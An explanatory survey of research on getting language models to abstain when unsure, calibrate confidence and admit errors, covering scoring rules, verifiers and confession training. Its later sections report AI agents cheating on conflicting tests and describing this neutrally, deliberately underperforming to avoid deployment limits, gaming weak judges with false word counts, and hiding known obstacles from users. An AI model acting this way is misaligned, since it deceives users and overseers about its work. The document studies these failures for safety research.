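Most tests of language models give points for right answers and nothing for wrong answers or "I don't know". Any guess with a chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", and a model that always guesses will rank above an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models keep guessing even after training meant to reduce false answers.

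In a review of ten widely used benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10. It could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a passable answer that contains a falsehood.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. For example, the instructions could be to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties. Stating the threshold lets a single model adapt and do best under every penalty, whereas with an unstated threshold a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others. A tester can check whether a model adapts by comparing its accuracy at several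 thresholds, without asking it for a confidence figure.

One objection, raised in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, is that the idea is old. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have long studied such penalties. They add the stated threshold and the proposal to change the main benchmarks, since a few separate tests of false answers would have little influence by comparison. They also argue that web search will not solve the problem by itself, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing. They concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories, because a biography with one false date is not as bad as one that is mostly invented.

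Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives that benchmark scoring causes models to guess, but they do not test this by changing the scoring and retraining a model. In early experiments for *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with either the usual all-or-nothing reward or one that penalised mistakes. On a test with penalties, the models trained with the usual reward scored lower in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. These results show that the training reward affects guessing, but not how far developers choose the all-or-nothing reward to do well on benchmarks.

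### Scores when mistakes cost points

At least one prominent benchmark now penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining or giving a partly right answer earns 0. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. Models are told in the instructions that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

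Only three of the 36 models tested in 2025 scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. The testing company behind the benchmark has since removed questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results for the new set. The share of wrong answers in this table follows from the published figures:

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score |
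|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | New | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus but scored lower because it guessed more. The Claude models from 2026 score much higher mainly because they answer more questions correctly, not because they are better at deciding when to decline. When Claude 4.1 Opus could not give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest score on the new set, did so about 57% of the time, although the questions it still gets wrong may be ones where a lack of knowledge is harder to detect.

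Artificial Analysis calls this figure the *hallucination rate*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest, at 4%, so current models can decline most of the questions they cannot answer. But the rate doesn't measure how many questions a model gets right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate, at 8%, and a model that declined everything would score 0%.

The third batch of First Proof also gave negative marks for wrong proofs. A weaker approach is to remove credit. In the version of Harvey's legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, work with a serious fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This penalizes fabrication in work that would otherwise have passed, but a model that would have scored zero anyway has no reason not to invent an answer.

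### Questions with no right answer

If nobody could answer a question from the information given, the chance of being right is close to zero, and even a small penalty for a wrong answer should make a model abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do so, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which can't be answered without the dog's weight. Other questions have false premises, have no known answer or concern events after the model's training. A reply counts as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out the problem.

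The 20 models, from 2024 and early 2025, abstained on nearly all of one set of questions about things nobody knows, but on almost none of a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made little difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two open reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from. This happened even on mathematics and science problems, where reasoning training improves accuracy. The researchers had made some of these problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, and the models often invented the missing information. Letting the models reason for longer increased their accuracy but did not improve abstention, and sometimes made it worse.

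Another comparison suggests that the training reward is a cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an open model, Tülu 3, after each training stage. Abstention mostly improved in the early stages, then fell after the stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues, because such a reward gives no credit for recognising that a question has no answer.

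The models often had the information they needed to abstain. Their written reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models detect internally when a problem is unsolvable but still fail to abstain. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model and increased unnecessary abstention only slightly. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

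### Telling a model the penalty

A developer can state the penalty in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Zong and colleagues tested this in *I-CALM* with questions about little-known facts. Whenever a model abstained, they asked for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

Some of their prompts also offered points for abstaining. If abstaining earns *a* points and a right answer earns *R*, the threshold becomes (λ + *a*)/(*R* + λ). The table compares this threshold with what GPT-5 mini did:

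| Points for right / wrong / abstaining | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Increasing the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have stopped GPT-5 mini from answering almost anything, but its behaviour hardly changed. A large reward for abstaining had more effect, though the model still gave 68% of its right answers when abstaining earned 40 times as much as being right. The stated points influenced the model, but it did not choose the options that would maximise its expected score.

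A program outside the model can apply the threshold exactly. On GPT-5 mini, using a program to release only the answers with the highest stated confidence worked slightly better than the full *I-CALM* prompt. That prompt combines stated points, a request for confidence and principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. When both methods answered 56.4% of questions, 32.3% of answers were wrong with the program and 35.5% with the prompt. The prompt did better on the other two models, by about one percentage point on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and six on Llama 3 8B.

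### Training a model to abstain or filtering its answers

Terven and colleagues compared prompting, training the model to abstain, and leaving the model unchanged while a separate step decides which answers to release. They used Qwen3-14B, an open model, on short factual questions, with confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%.

For the first method, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high reward more likely. They tried four versions of the reward and training schedule. For the second, they used P(True), the model's own estimate of the chance that its answer is right. One filter used this estimate directly, and another corrected it using 500 questions with known answers. They also trained a *selector*, a modified copy of the model that learned from 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer is right.

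All the training and correction used questions from TriviaQA. The researchers then tested each method on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, a different set. A right answer earned 1 minus the threshold and a wrong one lost the threshold, which gives the same rule as before on a different scale. Scores are per 100 questions, averaged over the two thresholds:

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong | Score |
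|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold | 79% | 43% | −14.1 | 57% | 74% | −27.9 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 28% | 22% | 0.9 | 10% | 49% | −2.3 |
| P(True), uncorrected | 71% | 36% | −7.5 | 51% | 70% | −22.9 |
| P(True), corrected | 20% | 23% | 2.4 | 11% | 64% | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 31% | 15% | 4.2 | 10% | 43% | −1.2 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

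Correcting P(True) did not change which answers ranked highest, but it turned a loss on TriviaQA into a gain by making the threshold match the actual probability that an answer was correct. The corrected filter was still crude, releasing only two of 2,000 answers at the 85% threshold, while the selector released about a fifth.

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious, but the differences between the four versions varied too much from run to run to show which changes helped. This kind of training compares several responses to the same question, so if the model answers every time, the penalty lowers all the rewards equally and does not train the model to abstain.

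On NQ-Open, no method did better than abstaining on every question. This was partly because the grading program required an exact match. A person who reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT found that 40 the program had marked wrong were right. These corrections raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.4, close to zero, and barely changed its advantage on TriviaQA. The study tested one fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better on both sets.

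### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Statistical methods can limit a system's error rate on future questions, rather than only finding a threshold that worked in a test, but they differ in which responses the limit covers. *Conformal abstention*, as Terven and colleagues describe it, limits the chance that a request receives a wrong answer, and counts abstentions as harmless. With a limit of 5%, a system that receives 1,000 questions and answers only 100 could stay within the limit even if 50 of those answers, or half, were wrong.

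*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) instead limits the error rate among the answers the system releases. The developer runs the model on *calibration questions* with known answers and counts the errors above each of several candidate confidence thresholds. An observed error rate may be low by luck, so the method adds a safety margin. It then picks the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping the error rate plus the margin within the limit.

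In the simpler version, the margin is √(ln(*K*/*δ*) / 2*n*), where *n* is the number of answers released, *K* is the number of thresholds tried and *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose the 1,000 questions from the earlier example are the calibration questions, and the developer wants an error rate of at most 10% with *δ* = 10%:

| Lowest confidence released | Answers released | Observed error rate | Margin | Upper limit |
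|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 400 | 2.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| 92% | 600 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 800 | 8.0% | 4.8% | 12.8% |
| 40% | 1,000 | 18.4% | 4.3% | 22.7% |

The method sets the confidence threshold at 92%. At a threshold of 80%, the observed error rate was only 8%, but the method rejects that threshold because the true rate could plausibly be above 10%. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable. This can happen when a model is most confident about its errors, because no threshold can then separate them from its right answers.

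The proof requires the developer to fix the candidate thresholds before seeing the results. The procedure printed in the paper instead tries every confidence score in the calibration data as a threshold and leaves *K* out of the margin, so the proof does not cover it.

Even a valid guarantee applies only to the released answers as a group. In the example, 24 of the 600 released answers are wrong. If 60 of the 600 were about medicine, all 24 errors could be among them, which would make 40% of the medical answers wrong. A developer who needs to limit the error rate on medical questions has to calibrate on those questions separately.

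The guarantee also assumes that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions and that the model and its settings stay the same. The calibration data don't show how often the model errs on other kinds of question. The corrected P(True) filter of Terven and colleagues had no formal guarantee, but its results show how much the error rate can change with the source of the questions. At the 65% threshold, 23% of the answers it released were wrong on TriviaQA, where they had calibrated it, and 63% were wrong on NQ-Open. When the questions, model or settings change, a developer needs newly marked answers to recalibrate, but may not notice this until wrong answers have reached users.

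### Abstaining after an exchange between two models

A system can also decide whether to answer based on whether its answer survives questioning, as Aletheia's verifier did when it left four First Proof problems unanswered. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested a version in which one model, the *prover*, defends an answer to a multiple-choice question with three to five separate claims. A second model, the *verifier*, can accept the argument, reject it or challenge its weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer. The verifier can take up to 12 turns.

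The verifier receives the prover's claims but not its private reasoning. The system releases an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it under questioning. If the prover changed its answer, the system treats the new one as uncertain even if the verifier accepts it.

On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. The pair released answers to 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were right. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini released answers to 43%, and 97.6% of those were right. About 63% of the answers the GPT pair withheld were also right, so it withheld nearly half of all its right answers. Under the scoring rule, the Claude pair would score higher if a mistake cancelled out fewer than about two right answers, and the GPT pair would score higher if a mistake cancelled out more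 than that.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the verdicts of weaker pairs no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and in some cases the accepted answers were right less often than the rejected ones. A verifier that does not know the subject may accept a fluent argument for a wrong answer and reject a sound one. Using a verifier this way comes from *interactive proofs* in computer science, where there is a proven limit on how often a false claim can pass, but Sedoc and colleagues stress that this limit does not carry over to language models.

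### The cost of declining too often

A system can make few mistakes just by declining most questions. Zong and colleagues tried an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Llama 3 8B then answered only 0.2% of questions. GPT-5 mini answered 29% and withheld more than half of its right answers. The table compares this instruction with the full *I-CALM* prompt and with a plain request for an answer, for every 100 questions put to GPT-5 mini. The last three columns apply the scoring rule with no points for abstaining:

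| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 45 | 52 | 3 | 45 | −6 | −110 |
| *I-CALM* | 36 | 20 | 44 | 36 | 16 | −24 |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 | 23 | 16 | 3 |

With the most cautious prompt, the model withholds half of its right answers, but this is the only one of the three prompts with a positive score when the penalty for a mistake is 3 points. Whether a model declines too often therefore depends on both the penalty and how many right answers it withholds.

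The confidence threshold also depends on what happens after the system declines. If the user has to act at once and will otherwise guess, abstaining may lose a point. With λ = 3, that lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. If the question instead goes to a specialist whose answer is worth half a point after accounting for the specialist's time, the threshold rises to 87.5%.

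## Training models to check themselves and admit errors

Thresholds and revision prompts rely on a model's existing ability to recognise its errors. Developers can also try to improve that ability through training. Kang and colleagues' models learned very little from examples of successful corrections, so most recent methods use reinforcement learning and reward the check itself.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, used self-critique to make training data. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using a principle from a written list, and then revised the answer. Anthropic trained the model on the revised answers so that it would give similar ones on its first attempt. In a second phase, a model chose the better of two answers according to the principles, and Anthropic used these choices to provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

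SCoRe, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, directly trains a model to correct its own answers. The model attempts each problem twice and gets a bonus if the second attempt is right where the first was wrong. Because a model can otherwise learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it, SCoRe begins with a stage that improves the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the model would have written before training. The reward is for right answers, so the model gets none for admitting that its second attempt is wrong.

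### Rewarding a proof and the model's own mark for it

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gets some reward for admitting its errors. Training for mathematics usually compares a model's final answer with an answer key. But a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and a proof has no final answer to compare. The researchers therefore needed a verifier that could grade whole proofs.

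Researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to mark a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scored 0. They then trained a verifier to write an analysis of each proof and end with a mark. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and the experts' mark, so it received a reward of 0.5 if it gave a mark of 0.5 to a proof with a fatal error.

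This reward did not depend on which faults the verifier listed, so the verifier could give a flawed proof the right mark and justify it with a fault that did not exist. To fix this, experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used these grades to train a second checker. It judges whether the alleged faults are real and whether they justify the mark. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the second checker's score, so invented faults lowered the reward.

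The average quality score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before. But the quality scores came from the second checker, and the training rewarded the verifier for earning high scores from that checker, so the rise is weak evidence that the analyses improved.

Next, the researchers trained a generator to write proofs, with the verifier's mark as its reward. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. It could repair faults that the verifier pointed out, but it did not judge its own work as strictly. They therefore added its self-assessment to the reward:

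0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the model's own mark × quality of its self-assessment

The verifier supplies the mark for the proof and the score for the quality of the self-assessment. The accuracy of the model's own mark is again 1 minus the gap between the two marks. If the self-assessment gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

| Verifier's mark for the proof | Model's own mark | Reward |
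|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model marks it honestly and nothing if the model marks it as perfect. The model can't gain by writing bad proofs and admitting it, because even a correct proof that it wrongly marks as worthless earns 0.76. It earns the most by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes. The instructions also include a threat: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

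The model's mark is a verdict on the proof, not the probability that the proof is correct. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless. The self-assessment part of the reward then averages 0.144 for a mark of 1, 0.12 for 0.5 and 0.096 for 0. The model maximizes this part of the reward by marking the proof as perfect, despite the 40% chance that it is worthless.

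As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and experts took longer to mark its proofs. The researchers automated the marking by running the verifier several times on each new proof and having the second checker review every alleged fault. A proof received the lowest mark that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no alleged fault was confirmed. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its marks agreed well with experts' judgements.

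For the hardest contests, the final model generated 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematical experts then judged the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for another, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the solved problems had passed all 64 checks. On the others, the model had usually found real faults in its own proofs.

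These results are good evidence for the self-assessment, because the experts' judgements played no part in the reward. Some other results are less independent. On 91 problems at school-competition level, DeepSeek's model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five branches of mathematics, but the judge was DeepSeek's own verifier, which had also been used to train the model. No experiment compared the model with one trained on the proof mark alone, so it is unclear how much the extra reward for self-assessment contributed.

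### Training a model only to check

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, separated the two skills. They took three small Qwen2.5 models and trained one copy of each to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. Each batch of judging exercises had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not do well by always giving the same verdict. The researchers then tested both copies on six sets of mathematics problems, and also had them judge solutions by another model:

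| Model size and training | Problems solved | Tokens per problem | Verdicts right (before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% (45.6%) |
| 1.5 billion, checking | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% (45.6%) |
| 3 billion, solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% (59.8%) |
| 3 billion, checking | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% (59.8%) |
| 7 billion, solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% (64.5%) |
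| 7 billion, checking | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% (64.5%) |

Models trained only to check solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and wrote much less. One likely reason is that the checking exercises also gave practice in solving, since the work of Zhou and colleagues suggested that judging a solution often requires solving the problem.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check answers. Their results support this for the two smaller models. But training the largest model to solve problems improved its verdicts by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points gained by training it to check. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect the gap seen in the smaller models to appear in leading models, which are far larger.

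The researchers attribute the shorter solutions to better-timed checks. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions, and the models trained to check recovered from them more often. However, Phan and colleagues found that inserted mistakes are easier for a model to notice than its own. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the smallest and largest models their best average scores, 22.7% and 40.3%, and brought the middle one within 0.1 points of its best.

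### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward for right answers alone pays as much for a lucky guess as for knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a method called RLCR, in which the model states a confidence *q* after its answer and the reward subtracts the Brier score:

- a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)²
- a wrong answer earns −*q*²

At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer scores only −0.01. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*². This is highest when *q* equals *p*, meaning the model states its true chance of being right. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

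If the model's stated confidence equals its chance *p* of being right, its average reward is *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but it earns 0, which is never more than *p*².

Other proper scoring rules can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than a real attempt. Under a logarithmic rule, a right answer scores 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one scores ln(1 − *q*), where *q* is the model's stated confidence. If *q* equals the model's actual chance of being right, *p*, its average score is *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is below zero whenever *p* is less than about 65%. Below that threshold, the model would score higher by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating almost no confidence in it. Doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR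 has the same effect when *p* is below 50%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether models exploit this. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters under each reward, on questions about supplied documents (some of them missing) and on mathematics. The last four columns give the share of right answers:

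| Reward | Wrong answers pay below | Documents, easy | Documents, medium | Documents, hard | Mathematics, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% |
| RLCR | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% |
| RLCR, double penalty | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

With the two faulty rewards, the model declined many questions it could have answered, and could reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On the document questions, its accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard ones, as the theory predicts. But the double penalty barely changed accuracy on a different set of mathematics problems.

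RLCR itself greatly improved calibration. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions for which they had removed some of the necessary passages, then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets:

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
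| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On similar questions, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Much of this improvement came from the reward, since the error was only 0.09 even when the model did not first write an analysis of its uncertainty. On the other sets, RLCR did better than the alternatives, but its error was still large, at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, a separate confidence model matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

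### What trained confidence measures

A study of ten small open models suggests why trained confidence transfers poorly to new subjects. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained the models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the right option. The training and test questions covered different topics.

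Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04), and after training the correlation was 0.73. Part of the rise may come from a change in how the researchers measured confidence, because they asked the models for a number before training and read confidence from the models' activations afterwards.

Yax and colleagues then compared this confidence with *output consistency*, which measures how far a model concentrates its probability on a single option, right or wrong. A model that gives a wrong option 95% has high consistency and an accuracy near zero. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations were:

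| Test questions | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test problems closely resembled those used in training, while the medical ones came from different specialties. When the researchers tested arithmetic-trained models on medicine or science, the models' confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The less an individual question resembled the training data, the more the confidence reflected consistency.

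When a model's confidence follows how consistently it answers, it can be high even if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Measuring agreement among repeated answers has the same problem. After training, Qwen3.5-9B was far too confident on many medical questions where it reliably chose the wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy was often lower.

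Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and that the two may not differ inside the model. On familiar topics, the model can learn from its training record where it tends to be wrong, much as an outside observer could, but that knowledge does not carry over to unfamiliar topics. The study used questions that models answered without reasoning first, so it does not directly test methods such as RLCR. But it gives developers a reason to train a model's confidence on questions from every subject in which they want to rely on it.

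### Rewarding an honest account of faults

Sometimes a model recognises that something is wrong but leaves it out of its report. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents cheated on programming tasks whose tests conflicted with the specification. In 97% of them, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning. In many reports to the user, the agent described the special case only in neutral terms, such as a "compatibility value", without admitting that it broke the specification.

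Asking a model for a separate report on its conduct may not help. In a small case study, *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model gave an answer and filled in a structured record of its conduct in the same response, and the record largely mirrored the answer.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report whether its answers followed instructions. After answering, the model receives a system message with a request for a *confession*, which lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it gained by cheating and can gain more by admitting it.

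OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, so the share of violations the model didn't confess must be higher. For example, if the model had broken its instructions in a third of cases, it would have failed to confess about 13% of its violations.

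Most of the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. Confessions therefore add little protection against sincere errors. For example, a model that wrongly believes American labels must list eight allergens would not know to confess the error. Confessions also don't prevent misbehaviour, though a system could use them to withhold an answer or send it to a person.

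A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective, where earlier it might have said it was unsure. When it had behaved well, its confessions hardly changed, because they were mostly accurate already.

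Results on one test appeared to get worse after training. In this test, the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it gave some deliberately wrong answers. After training, it often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%. Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases. They also compared how well a monitor performed using the model's confessions and using its written reasoning. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions, but several of the tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which confessions are not designed to report.

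Models may also admit to faults they don't have. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested models without this training and found that Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A developer who measures only how many faults a model admits would miss these false admissions.

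Training the same model to answer and to confess could in theory make its answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporting into an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. The system switches the adapter off while the model writes its main answer, so training it cannot change that answer.

### Learning to satisfy the checker

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can increase its reward by exploiting flaws in the check instead of improving its work. More training gives it more chances to find those flaws.

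In reinforcement learning experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, a language model helped to judge the agent's actions. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept failed attempts. An extra check on style stopped this trick. A similar problem can arise without such training, when a model writes for a verifier. *QED* describes proof-writing models that quietly strengthened an assumption or proved only a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. The proof itself could be valid, as with the misread Erdős problems.

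A check based on agreement is especially easy to satisfy. Some methods train a model without an answer key by treating its most common answer to each question as right. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rewards the model for agreeing with itself. In the paper's example, only about 70% of the most common answers were right at first, but about 95% of the rewards were correct, because when the most common answer was wrong, other wrong answers still correctly earned nothing. As training made the model's answers more alike, more wrong answers matched the most common one and were rewarded, and the share of correct rewards fell to about 80%.

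Pan and colleagues reduced the problem by training the same model as a verifier at the same time. The verifier learned to accept the most common answers and reject the rarest. If it rejected most of the solutions that led to a question's most common answer, the system dropped that question from training. More than 90% of rewards then stayed correct throughout training. On four test sets with known answers, the three models scored 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than with agreement alone. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on its own mathematics solutions rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. But on difficult science questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B's verdicts fell slightly, from 56.9% to 55.2%.

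DeepSeekMath-V2 also kept improving its verifier as the generator changed, and the experts' marks suggest that its proofs actually improved. Neither result shows that a verifier can keep up with a generator indefinitely. Both come from mathematics, where researchers can check whether the model has improved or has only learned to get higher scores from its verifier.

OpenAI tested the objection by using a judge it knew was weak. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence whatever its real length. According to a stronger evaluator, the judge became less accurate during training. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

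Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing the expected rewards of cheating and honesty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a program that only appears to work. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. If the model also lies in its confession, it might again fool the judge half the time. But it can easily show how it cheated, and a judge can easily confirm an admission that points to the evidence. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, the model can expect more reward for confessing honestly than for lying.

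The argument is strongest for deliberate and obvious cheating, such as false word counts. It is weaker if the model can admit a small fault and leave out a serious one. To catch that, the judge would have to confirm that nothing worse had happened, which is as hard as checking the original answer. If the model could predict which omissions the judge would miss, it would have less incentive to be honest. The word-count experiment does not test this, because the fault was easy to confirm once the model had pointed it out.

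## How the checks perform in deployed agents and with users

Benchmark answers can be checked against a key, but someone who gives an agent a long task may have only the agent's own report to judge the work by. Agents can therefore present unfinished or unchecked work as complete, a failure that question-answering tests do not measure.

### Reports of unfinished work

Agents often stop with part of a difficult task undone. In *Vestrum*, Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 on eight tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 Hard, which grades software work with tests the agent cannot see. The agent passed 63.7% of the 150 tests on average and failed at least one test on every task. On one task it passed 11 of 12, so a user looking over the result might easily have thought it was finished.

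A useful report from an agent tells the user what remains undone and what got in the way. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, are worse at this than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The card's overview, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes the omitted obstacles as "known", so the models had noticed them. It also reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

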